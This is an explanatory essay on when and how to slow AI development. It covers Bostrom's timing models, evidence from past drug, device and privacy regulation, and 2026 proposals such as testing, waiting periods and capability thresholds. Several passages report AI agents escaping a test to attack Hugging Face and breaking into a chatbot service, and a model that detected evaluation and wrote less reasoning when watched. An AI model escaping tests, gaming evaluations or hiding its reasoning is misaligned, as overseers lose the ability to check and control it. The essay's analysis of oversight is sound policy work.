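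The much-quoted figure of 97% comes from a short calculation. The average person alive today can expect to live about 40 more years. Bostrom supposes that a friendly superintelligence would learn how to stop ageing, so that everyone would always have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That rate is about 0.07% a year, which works out to an average of 1,400 more years (1/0.0007). Let x be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone immediately. Building it now increases life expectancy if:

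(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is less than about 97%.

This result depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. The calculation also compares launching immediately with never launching, which leaves out the benefit of making the system safer first. Bostrom didn't intend it as a recommendation.

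#### Waiting for safety

In Bostrom's later models, people can wait. Each year of waiting, safety researchers remove some share of the remaining risk, but 2.5% of the people still alive die of ordinary causes. The best delay ends when another year of safety work is no longer worth those deaths. The table shows the best delay for several cases, calculated from the formula in Bostrom's appendix.

| Chance of disaster if launched today | Safety work removes 1% of the remaining risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
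|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

People should wait longest when the risk is high and safety work is progressing fairly slowly. If the work goes very fast, they soon have a safe system, and if it makes almost no progress, waiting usually isn't worthwhile.

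The "None" entries are startling, and so is the risk that people would accept after waiting. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, then under this calculation they should launch as soon as the risk falls to about 19%. Another year of work would then reduce the chance of disaster by about two percentage points, but ordinary deaths during that year would take away about as much expected life as the lower risk would save. The calculation treats these losses as equivalent, although a disaster would kill everyone at once.

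In Bostrom's model, people who care less about the distant future should wait longer, because those extra centuries are worth less to them. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, discounting the future by 3% a year lengthens the best delay from 8 months to 2.6 years. But if life after superintelligence were also twice as good as life now, the best delay would be zero again. People who are reluctant to gamble with their lives should also wait somewhat longer. Bostrom thinks giving priority to the worst-off would shorten the delay, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and can't wait as long.

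#### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom's most useful model divides the wait into stages. Until a system capable enough to be dangerous exists, researchers can only study weaker ones and guess which lessons will carry over. Once it exists, they can study it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. He expects very rapid safety progress for the first few weeks or months of this stage, fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns.

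If that is right, a month's pause after the system exists is worth much more than a month's pause years earlier. In most of the cases he tries, the best plan is to pause at that point for months or a few years. In many of them, it is even best to speed up the earlier stage to reach the pause sooner. He summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning fast development followed by a deliberate delay before full deployment.

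He also models safety tests with uncertain results. The best plan is then a rule for what to do after each result, rather than a fixed launch date. If the system keeps passing, people should launch it early, and if it keeps failing, they should keep working on it. Testing is valuable only if decision-makers are willing to let the results change their plans, and that is in doubt when the decision-maker is a company with rivals a few months behind.

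The strategy depends on the dangerous system staying under control while researchers examine it. Bostrom treats the risk as arising at launch, but the attack on Hugging Face suggests that some of it comes earlier. If systems are already dangerous during testing, the argument for reaching that stage quickly is much weaker. On the other hand, models that can escape from a test may also be good enough to teach researchers a great deal, which would make this a better time to pause than 2023 was.

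### The people the model leaves out

Bostrom limits the paper to the interests of people already alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. On this view, extinction is bad because it kills the people living now, not because it prevents later generations from existing. He leaves what he calls the impersonal view, which counts future generations, for another time.

Bostrom argued in 2003 that each second of delay in settling space might mean the loss of more than ten trillion potential human lives. He still concluded that safety matters far more than speed, because galaxies will last for billions of years. By his estimate, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

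The two papers don't contradict each other. Bostrom already wrote in 2003 that someone who cares only about existing people would have to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk that those people will die of old age. His 2026 paper works out that side of the argument in detail and leaves out the other.

Changing a single number, the yearly danger of waiting, shows the effect of the choice. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder 2021) asks how long to wait if the aim is for humanity to survive. Waiting is worthwhile as long as a year of safety work reduces the risk from AI by more than that year adds in risk from other sources, such as nuclear war. In Bostrom's model, the danger of waiting is the 2.5% of people who die each year, while in a model like Binder's it is the much smaller chance that all of humanity dies out for some other reason.

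Suppose that chance is 0.1% a year. Take the same 20% risk from AI, falling by 10% a year. Someone who wants existing people to live as long as possible should wait 8 months, while someone who wants humanity to survive should wait about 29 years, until the risk from AI is below 1%. The two agree on every fact about AI. (Even so, Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.)

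#### Häggström's reply and others

*Full speed ahead!* is the angriest reply. It is by Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk and counts Bostrom among the thinkers who influenced him most. He complains that whenever someone objects to the reckless conclusion, Bostrom can disown it by saying he was only exploring one moral view. He thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first, at a time when policymakers might act on it.

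Häggström also objects that the paper measures how long and how well people live, but largely ignores what they want. Many people care about what happens to humanity after their death. He suspects ordinary people would think it crazy to be asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000. He considers it unacceptable paternalism to impose a gamble on people on the grounds that they are confused about their own interests.

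Häggström's best point is that a surgeon needs the patient's consent even when the operation is obviously a good idea, whereas launching superintelligence would operate on everyone, including people who had refused. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree first, but doesn't demand unanimity, which would amount to a ban. Bostrom's surgery comparison is therefore a much stronger argument for letting people choose the operation than for letting a company choose it for them. Sick people could fairly reply that nobody asks for their consent to a delay either. But a government that delays a cure leaves them with the illness they already have, while a failed launch would kill healthy people who never agreed to take part.

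Other readers found different gaps when Bostrom published the paper online. One reran his basic model, assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, this assumption lengthens the best delay from 8 months to about 11 years and cuts the risk of disaster at launch from 19% to about 6%. Even someone who cares much less about the distant future than about living people could therefore reject most of the "None" entries in the table.

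Several readers argued that the paper underrates ways to extend life without superintelligence. If medicine could slow ageing, waiting would be much less deadly. Bostrom models such a breakthrough and finds that it would justify longer delays, but he doesn't estimate how likely it is, so it has no effect on his main results. Specialised AI might even provide the breakthrough, which would turn the best argument for hurrying into an argument for using existing AI. Some readers added that a bad outcome might be worse than death, for instance if a few people used superintelligence to dominate everyone else, whereas immediate death is the worst result in Bostrom's models.

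Bostrom answered that he gives the person-affecting view some weight but doesn't endorse it as the whole truth, and that working out its consequences separately is a normal way to do philosophy. He also argued that voters and governments care much more about living people than about possible people in the far future. This is broadly true of government spending, but it doesn't follow that voters would be indifferent to human extinction. In the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the paper's specific numbers.

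He is also more doubtful about policy than his slogan suggests. The paper lists many ways in which a pause could go wrong, such as driving the work into secret military projects or becoming permanent. He is most attracted to a pause in which the leading developer uses some of its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new enforcement authority and ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he estimates that any such lead would be only a few months, and in many of his models the best pause is longer.

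## What earlier caution and earlier haste have cost

The models of waiting depend on the losses from needless caution and from haste, and nobody has good figures for either in AI. But economists have measured the losses from several earlier rules, and some well-known products did great damage before governments restricted them.

### American medicines after 1962

Until 1962, an American drug company could sell a new medicine unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided within 180 days that the company hadn't shown it to be safe. Congress then abolished the deadline, demanded proof that medicines work, and gave the FDA control over tests on patients. Critics blame these changes for a "drug lag", in which Americans got new medicines later than other people or not at all.

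Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that an average of 41.5 medicines with a new chemical formula reached the US market each year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many would have appeared without the 1962 drug law, he used the earlier relationship between the number of new drugs and the size of the drug market. This predicted about 41 a year, so he attributed the whole fall to the law. The prediction was based on only 15 years of data, but a comparison with Britain supports his conclusion. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, and about half as many in 1966–71.

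Fewer new drugs would be good news if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman went through the American Medical Association's evaluations of drugs, and classed a drug as questionable if the evidence that it worked was weak or a cheaper one would have done as well. He put 16 of the 80 evaluated drugs from 1960–62 in this class, and 9 of the 94 from 1964–70. Applying those shares to the yearly totals gives a rough idea of what the law kept out:

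| | Before the law | After the law | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs a year | 41.5 | 16.1 | 25.4 |
| Questionable (20% before, 10% after) | 8.3 | 1.5 | 6.8 |
| Useful | 33.2 | 14.6 | 18.6 |

On these figures, the law blocked almost three useful medicines for every questionable one. Peltzman thought an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have done about as well. That is a little harsh, since the share of new drugs that were questionable halved, though the numbers are small enough for this to be chance. He estimated that the net loss to consumers was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on their drug purchases.

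Whether blocking one bad drug justifies losing three good ones depends on what the bad drug would have done. Blocking a useless drug mostly saves money, which doesn't justify the loss, but blocking a drug that kills people easily could. Peltzman's paper leaves out the law's effects on safety, so it can't show how many of the blocked drugs were dangerous.

Generic medicines, copies of drugs whose patents have expired, avoid part of this problem because doctors already know that the originals work. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) reports that by 2015 the FDA typically took 42 months to approve one. In 2017 it began giving priority to drugs with few competing makers, and approvals rose from 54 a month to 73. Prescription prices, adjusted for inflation, had risen 3.7% in the two years before the change and fell 1.5% in the next two. Changes in Medicaid enrolment, the public insurance for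 people on low incomes, may explain some of the fall. Mulligan concludes that patients gained more from competition than they lost from weaker incentives to invent new drugs. Doctors learn almost nothing about a generic during a 42-month wait, so the wait is hard to defend on any theory, including premise 4.

Faster approval of new drugs is harder to judge. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the FDA, which in return promises quicker decisions. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimated that quicker decisions saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. It put the years lost to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons at 56,000 at most.

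One of the withdrawn drugs, Vioxx, was an arthritis medicine that Merck sold from 1999 to 2004 and that raised the risk of heart attacks. The 56,000 figure relied on side effects that patients, doctors and companies chose to report, and most side effects go unreported. Researchers instead used the records of a large Californian health plan to estimate that Vioxx killed between 38,720 and 61,600 Americans. If each lost about 16 years of life, the total is between 630,000 and a million years. An FDA official dismissed these deaths as the product of a mathematical model, and a slower FDA might have approved Vioxx too. But if the estimate is even half right, Vioxx alone cancelled out everything that faster approvals had gained.

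### Implants and lawsuits

Companies can also hold back because they fear being sued. In the 1980s, chemical companies such as DuPont sold plastics to makers of medical implants. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its product proved defective, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the material and had far more money. Suppliers then began to withdraw from the whole implant business.

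*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compared American patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. Implant patenting fell 36% relative to other devices after 1990, even excluding jaw and breast implants, which were the subjects of the lawsuits. American companies cut back more than foreign ones, which could more easily buy materials elsewhere, so lower demand from patients probably wasn't the main cause. In 1998 Congress exempted material suppliers from most of this liability, and patenting recovered gradually four to five years later.

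Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting any injuries patients avoided because riskier devices never reached them. They call their result an exception, because two earlier large studies found that greater liability goes with more research or patenting on average, perhaps because it encourages companies to invent safer products. Their later study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, found that lawsuits reduced launches of the kinds of device involved, but didn't slow the companies' patenting and seemed to push the companies towards safer designs.

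Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where suppliers might withdraw in the same way. One company sells a frontier model to many others, as DuPont did with its plastic. If one hospital's misuse of a model could ruin its developer, the developer might stop selling to hospitals. But a developer knows much more about its model than DuPont knew about jaw implants, so there is a better case for holding it responsible for the model's faults.

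Loosening rules can lead to more new products. In *Regulating the Innovators* (2025), Rogers studied established types of medical device that the FDA had moved into a less strict category. According to Fiedler's *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, moving a type out of the strictest category added about 15 patents a year to a base of 8, and 2.3 new devices a year to a base of 0.5. Rogers found no increase in severe injuries and other serious events, though Fiedler calls those results mixed and somewhat noisy. The FDA presumably loosened the rules on devices it had come to understand, so the study is a good argument for relaxing rules as knowledge improves, but a much weaker one for starting without them.

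### Privacy rules and small companies

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, limits what companies can do with personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue. It is the closest precedent for strict rules on software.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared because of the GDPR, and the arrival of new ones fell by half. The law doesn't seem to have kept out only unsuccessful apps. NBER's summary of the research, *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, reports that the number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40%, almost as much as the total number of new apps. Apps did become less intrusive, which was the purpose of the law, and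 the study doesn't estimate what that was worth to people.

GDPR's effect on investment is less clear. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared young technology companies in the EU with American ones. Deals in the EU fell 17.6% relative to those in the United States, and the money per deal fell 39.6%, according to MediaPost's *GDPR Has Chilling Effect On EU Tech Funding*. Later work found that American investors made 21% fewer EU deals relative to their American ones, according to NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment*. It also found that this decline eased over time and that there was no statistically significant fall among European investors. These relative figures exaggerate the loss if money moved from the EU to the United States. If an investor backs a company in Boston instead of one in Berlin, the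 gap between the American and European counts widens by two deals, but the total number of deals stays the same.

Rules that apply only to larger companies have a different drawback, because they can discourage smaller companies from growing. Before 2018, a French company that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council, share profits with its staff and take on other duties. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023) found that companies just below the threshold innovated less, apparently because they didn't want to grow past it. Using a model of the whole economy, they estimated that the rules reduced innovation by 5.4% and did as much harm as a permanent 2.2% cut in consumption. The rules reduced only minor innovation. In their summary of the research, Aghion and colleagues explain that a company willing to accept the costs of crossing the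 threshold may as well try something ambitious. They note that they estimated only the costs of the rules, and that workers may value the protection highly.

That is mildly reassuring for frontier AI developers, which are far above any such threshold, but less so for a start-up deciding whether to grow large enough to be covered by an AI law.

### Thalidomide, asbestos and lead

Thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness, went on sale in West Germany in 1957. It caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children around the world. The United States largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept asking the manufacturer for more data until doctors in Europe identified the drug as the cause.

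People often cite the thalidomide case as proof that strict drug rules work, but Kelsey used the older, weaker law. The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, argues that the FDA would probably have approved the drug in the end, and quotes two drug researchers who thought that even the 1962 rules would not have stopped it. If so, the delay protected Americans mainly by giving the harm time to become visible elsewhere. That is an argument for waiting, but it depends on someone else going first. When companies release an AI model in most of the world on the same day, no country can learn from another's mistake before the release.

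Asbestos did its damage over a much longer period. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* dates the first clear and credible warning to 1898, but Britain didn't ban the material completely until 1999. The World Health Organization estimates that exposure at work still kills more than 200,000 people a year, because the cancers can take decades to appear. Scientists warned about leaded petrol in the 1920s, soon after it went on sale, but the last country to sell it for cars, Algeria, stopped only in 2021. Its toll is harder to count than thalidomide's, because lead does a little damage to the brains of a very large number of children.

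A few months of testing would not have fully revealed the harms of asbestos or lead. The worst mistake with both was ignoring warnings for decades after the products were in use, so these cases support monitoring and the power to withdraw a product more than they support delaying release.

The European Environment Agency points out that prevention has tangible, immediate costs that fall on identifiable people, while the costs of doing nothing are vaguer and come later. This is true of asbestos, but the people harmed by delays in making new drugs available are just as hard to see.

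### Counting false alarms

If governments often restricted harmless things, people would have good reason to be sceptical of the next warning. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, part of the agency's second report in 2013, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases that critics of regulation had called false alarms. They counted a case as a real false alarm only if a government had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the suspected risk did not exist. Only four of the 88 cases met both conditions.

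About a third of the 88 cases turned out to involve real risks. Critics had dismissed acid rain, for example, but an American government programme found that it was damaging high-altitude forests. In another third, including the effects of long-term mobile phone use, scientists hadn't settled the question. Most of the rest were alarms that no government had acted on, or rules that replaced one danger with another.

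The four genuine false alarms were an American corn disease, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and the swine flu of 1976. That January, 12 soldiers at a base in New Jersey caught a flu virus resembling the one that killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, and one soldier died. President Ford ordered vaccines for the entire population at a cost of $135 million, and 40 million people received them. The epidemic never came, and the vaccination programme led to some deaths.

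Ford's decision looks foolish only in hindsight. The 1968 flu epidemic had cost the country $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented a loss of that size, spending $135 million made sense as long as the probability of such an epidemic was above about 3.5%, before counting the vaccine's own risks. The planning was worse than the decision. An adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, but the committee never properly discussed the idea, and some members thought distribution would then take too long. Hansen and Tickner classify the episode as excessive caution, though giving a new vaccine to 40 million people within months could equally count as haste.

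The criteria behind the count of four false alarms have been criticised. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) argued that the original version of the study by Hansen and colleagues labelled highly uncertain risks as real when nobody had demonstrated harm, sometimes by treating a possible statistical association between a substance and a disease as a proven cause. Cox thinks this could explain why they found so few false alarms.

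The selection of cases matters as much as the criteria. Hansen and Tickner took most of their 88 cases from a handful of books and lists by people who think governments overreact. That should have made genuine false alarms easier to find, yet they found only four, which counts against those writers' view. But the lists cover only famous scares. They leave out the roughly 19 useful medicines a year that, on Peltzman's figures, never reached Americans, because nobody campaigned against drugs that didn't exist. The agency's first report has the opposite bias, since it includes only cases where officials ignored a warning. Measuring how often warnings are right would require listing every warning made in a given year, before the outcomes were known, and following them for decades.

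### Whether rules build trust

Rules might also help the industry they restrict. The OECD quotes a British government group which argued that precaution, properly applied, encourages innovation by giving people confidence that somebody is controlling the risks.

Aviation is the favourite example of regulation helping a new technology. In the 1920s, leaders of the American aircraft industry asked for federal safety rules because they thought the public was afraid to fly. Congress passed a law in 1926, the government began licensing pilots and certifying aircraft, and flying eventually became common and very safe. But people choose this example because it turned out well. Aircraft also became faster and cheaper to fly in, and the government paid airlines to carry mail, so we can't tell from this case alone how much the rules contributed.

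The studies of drugs and apps are a fairer test, since nobody chose them to make regulation look good. Peltzman considered whether FDA approval would make doctors trust new drugs more, which should have led companies to introduce more of them. Companies introduced far fewer. Janßen and colleagues estimate that the GDPR reduced total use of apps by about a third in the long run, even though the remaining apps were less intrusive. However, both studies end within a few years of the change in the law, and trust may take longer to grow.

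The implant lawsuits better support a related claim, that a bad product can damage a whole industry. Makers of other implants lost suppliers because of jaw and breast implants they had nothing to do with. A rule that kept the defective products off the market might have protected everyone else's research, so some of the 36% fall in patenting arguably resulted from haste.

Rules can also keep a product on the market by changing how companies make it. In the 1970s, scientists found that nitrites, which prevent botulism in cured meat, could form chemicals that cause cancer. American officials decided against a ban and in 1978 required bacon makers to use less nitrite and add a form of vitamin C or a similar chemical, which blocks the reaction. According to Hansen and Tickner, nearly all bacon had no detectable levels of the suspect chemicals within a year of the start of monitoring, and the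 meat was still protected against botulism.

### AI rules so far

It is too early to run the same kind of study on AI laws, since officials have been able to enforce the Californian and European rules for less than a year. The GDPR studies needed at least several months of data on thousands of deals or apps. Only a handful of companies make frontier models, so one company's decision to skip Europe would dominate any average. AI investment is also growing so quickly that a rule could noticeably slow that growth without making investment fall.

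The effects of orders against particular products are easier to trace. Italy's data-protection authority forced ChatGPT offline for about a month in the spring of 2023, until OpenAI changed its privacy practices. The American order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 lasted less than three weeks. We can learn little from either about permanent rules, which affect decisions that companies never announce. The first proper studies may overstate the lasting effect, as early GDPR results seem to have done.

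### A worst case with no precedent

All the harms in these studies left survivors who could count the dead and change the law. A disaster that killed everyone would leave no such record, so the absence of one from history is weak evidence that AI can't cause one. On a smaller scale, anyone who left out Vioxx when averaging the results of fast drug approvals would have concluded that speed was a clear success. A long run of AI releases that went well could mislead people in the same way.

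The finding that only four of 88 alleged false alarms were actually false alarms does not mean that warnings about AI are probably right. Most of those cases concerned chemicals, foods and diseases, which scientists could test or compare with something familiar. Even the officials who misjudged swine flu could draw on three earlier epidemics.

Past regulation is more useful for estimating what people lose by slowing down. Suppose AI rules did as much economic harm as Aghion and colleagues attribute to French labour laws, a permanent 2.2% cut in consumption. By Jones's figures, a year of life is worth about six times a year's spending. People alive today should then accept the loss if the rules lowered the chance of everyone dying by about 0.4 percentage points (2.2 divided by 6). If the loss were ten times as large, the rules would have to lower that chance by almost 4 points. French labour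 laws are a poor guide to the cost of an AI slowdown, but even a much larger loss could be worth accepting if the rules substantially reduced the danger. Whether they would depends on how they work and who obeys them, which we can't determine from the history of medicines, implants and apps.

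## Ways of slowing down and the objections to them

Slowing AI can mean anything from holding back a finished product for a few weeks to outlawing a whole line of research. The table lists the main options from mild to severe.

| Measure | What it delays | What the time is for | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Public access to a finished model | Repairing weaknesses the model could exploit | The company |
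| Testing before release | Release, and in some plans training and use inside the company | Finding dangerous abilities | Mostly companies today, a regulator under the proposed laws |
| Embedded outside evaluators | Nothing directly | Checking that a company does what it promised | Companies today, the law under Amodei's plan |
| Waiting period | Using a new model to build the next one | Studying the new model | Anthropic for itself, an agency under Amodei's plan |
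| Capability threshold | Training or release beyond a set level | Building safeguards for that level | A regulator under Amodei's plan (OpenAI hasn't said) |
| Pause | All work of some kind, for a time | Safety research or writing laws | The company or the government |
| Ban | The banned work, for good | Nothing, as it has no end | The government |

Amodei moved down this list during 2026. In June he asked for tests before release, in September for embedded evaluators and coordination between companies, and in November for waiting periods and thresholds written into law.

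### Testing a model like an aircraft

The main example of a staged release is still Anthropic's Mythos. According to a sceptical blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up a significant part of its several-month lead.

An opinion article in Observer, *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026), argues that companies should slow only the release of models. Drug companies constantly develop new compounds, some of them dangerous, but have to test them before they reach pharmacies. Similarly, the article argues, AI companies should keep building and training models but test each one thoroughly before making it widely available. The comparison works only if the danger starts when customers get the product. Unlike a drug, though, an AI system can get out of the laboratory by itself,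 as OpenAI's agents did when they broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face.

In his June essay, Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before carrying passengers. Under his plan, any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would need a qualified outsider to test it for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a release only because of one of these dangers, and the law would have to guard against political favouritism. The order that took Anthropic's own models offline that month had no such limits.

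Amodei said he had previously asked only for transparency because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, and a law written then might have missed the worst of them. He also wanted regulators to approve medicines that AI helps to discover faster, for instance by accepting computer predictions in place of some animal tests once the predictions are reliable. A drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process, so faster approval could save patients far more time than they would lose through a few months of testing AI models.

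The weak point of any such plan is its tests. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that when outside testers examined OpenAI's Astra model, it detected around half the time that it was being tested. When testers told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote much less of it. According to Rodriguez, the testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether the model was safe. OpenAI released it anyway, whereas an aviation regulator would have grounded a plane whose safety was this uncertain.

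### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the access an employee has. In his September essay, Amodei proposed them as the first of three steps, followed by coordination among companies in democratic countries and then agreements with other governments, including China's. He compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. According to NDTV Profit, they would examine training methods and internal risk assessments as well as finished models, and could publish their findings, subject to some limits on confidential information.

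These evaluators don't slow anything down, but without them outsiders can't tell whether a company is keeping a promise to wait. Six researchers from METR, the institute that investigated the Hugging Face attack, have had near-employee access at Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. OpenAI made a similar commitment. But thezvi writes that the companies have not given evaluators everything they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. METR's researchers have access because Anthropic agreed to it, unlike bank supervisors, who have legal authority.

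Amodei said a slowdown would be worthwhile only if companies used the time well. He wants them to improve their monitoring and the sealed environments where they run tests, make models' goals safer, learn to interpret what happens inside models, and design tests that models can't evade.

### Waiting before the next model

In November Amodei proposed a legal "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors with little or no human help. A company that finished a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build a better one. The regulator could extend the wait, and there would be narrow exceptions for safety work. Amodei compared the wait to the control rods that slow a nuclear reaction (Gupta, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*).

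The comparison is a good one, because the wait matters more as AI gets faster at building AI. The table shows how many generations of models a company could produce in a year if it couldn't start on one until it was allowed to use the one before. (The building times are invented.)

| Time to build the next model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
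| 60 days | 6.1 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 10 days | 36.5 | 15.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

If a company takes half a year to build a model, a 90-day wait sets it back by less than one generation a year. If AI could build a model in 10 days, the same wait would prevent about nine tenths of the generations. In practice the wait would slow progress less than this, because people and older models could continue the research in the meantime.

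Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, told TechCrunch that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The table supports him. With a 10-day building time and a 90-day wait, a company would still produce 3.7 generations a year, nearly twice as many as with a 180-day building time and no wait. Each generation could also be a bigger improvement than the last.

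### Thresholds that move

Under a capability threshold, or checkpoint, a company can go as fast as it likes until a model reaches a defined level, and then has to show that its safeguards are good enough before going further. Rodriguez compares this to a builder who has to prove that a skyscraper is sound before adding more floors. The length of the delay isn't fixed. It is short if the company has its proof ready, but can last three years if the proof takes that long.

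In the last of his five principles, Amodei considered two ways for the law to control the pace of frontier AI development. It could limit the computing power that companies use to make models more capable, or it could forbid them to train or deploy models above a threshold without matching safeguards. He prefers thresholds and wants a regulator to set them, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Limits on computing power are easier to measure but easier to get round. In 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones and was reportedly trained with a fraction of the computing power.

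Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own plan, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours after Amodei's. They also want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and they would add a limit on how much smarter than people AI may become. The limit would rise as confidence in safety grew and as people became more capable. They argue that people might be unable to control a system far beyond their understanding, even if its goals were exactly right, so better safeguards would not be enough to justify unlimited progress.

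Altman and Brockman propose to measure capability mainly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Lower is better, and a model that typically gives the correct next piece a probability of one in five has a perplexity of 5. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its models became much better at solving problems. The limit concerns how a model compares with a person, and perplexity doesn't show that either.

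OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can monitor what a model is doing, because more capable models have proved harder to monitor. That requirement is sensible, but the plan doesn't say who would enforce it. A cap that moves with the evidence resembles the one Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend, but their result assumes a regulator who can stop the company.

Another drawback of any threshold is that a company reaches it by building the dangerous model. Thieves could then steal the model, or it could try to escape.

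### Pauses and bans

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a pause until Congress passes comprehensive rules, and their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would add a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. A summary of the proposal defines superintelligent AI as systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" or could dominate humans, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

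That definition would be hard to apply. Anthropic's Claude has solved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to do for over 160 years, yet people still do many things better than any model. A court would have to decide how many human abilities a system must match before it becomes illegal.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does, under an agreement between the United States and China. Even under his plan, only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026).

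### What companies have done alone

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long, expensive stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Anthropic was using the time to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment, and Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay. The company had fixed more than 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems and moved dozens of engineers to safety and security teams, and it was moving over 100 more employees, according to UA.News. Smaller-scale research continued, so the company would make up some of the lost time.

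Anthropic also promised not to use any new frontier model for research on improving capabilities during the first 14 days after training. It had already delayed using one advanced model internally, according to Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate*.

Outsiders can't easily check any of this. As Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic knew the original November date, and the company itself decides when it is ready to start. It also decides which research is exempt from the 14-day rule as safety work. But the delay is probably real, because Anthropic had already listed it as a business risk in its October share prospectus, where a false statement could have brought legal trouble. A month later, Amodei presented the delay as an example to the industry. According to Gupta, Anthropic's shares rose about 9% on the day of his essay,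 so investors don't seem to have minded much.

According to InfoCom, OpenAI's pause in September was a reaction to trouble with its own agents, one of which got into a public chatbot service during a training task. Altman and Brockman say the pause covered training and evaluation of the company's most capable models and came "at a real competitive cost". Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a rare example of a company deciding not to deploy a model that was nearly ready. Anthropic's six-week delay, by contrast, applied to a model that didn't exist yet.

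These examples show that a company can slow down alone. But according to Rodriguez, OpenAI's 2025 safety framework said the company might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

### The bills in Congress

Congress was considering three serious bills on frontier AI in early December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

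| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
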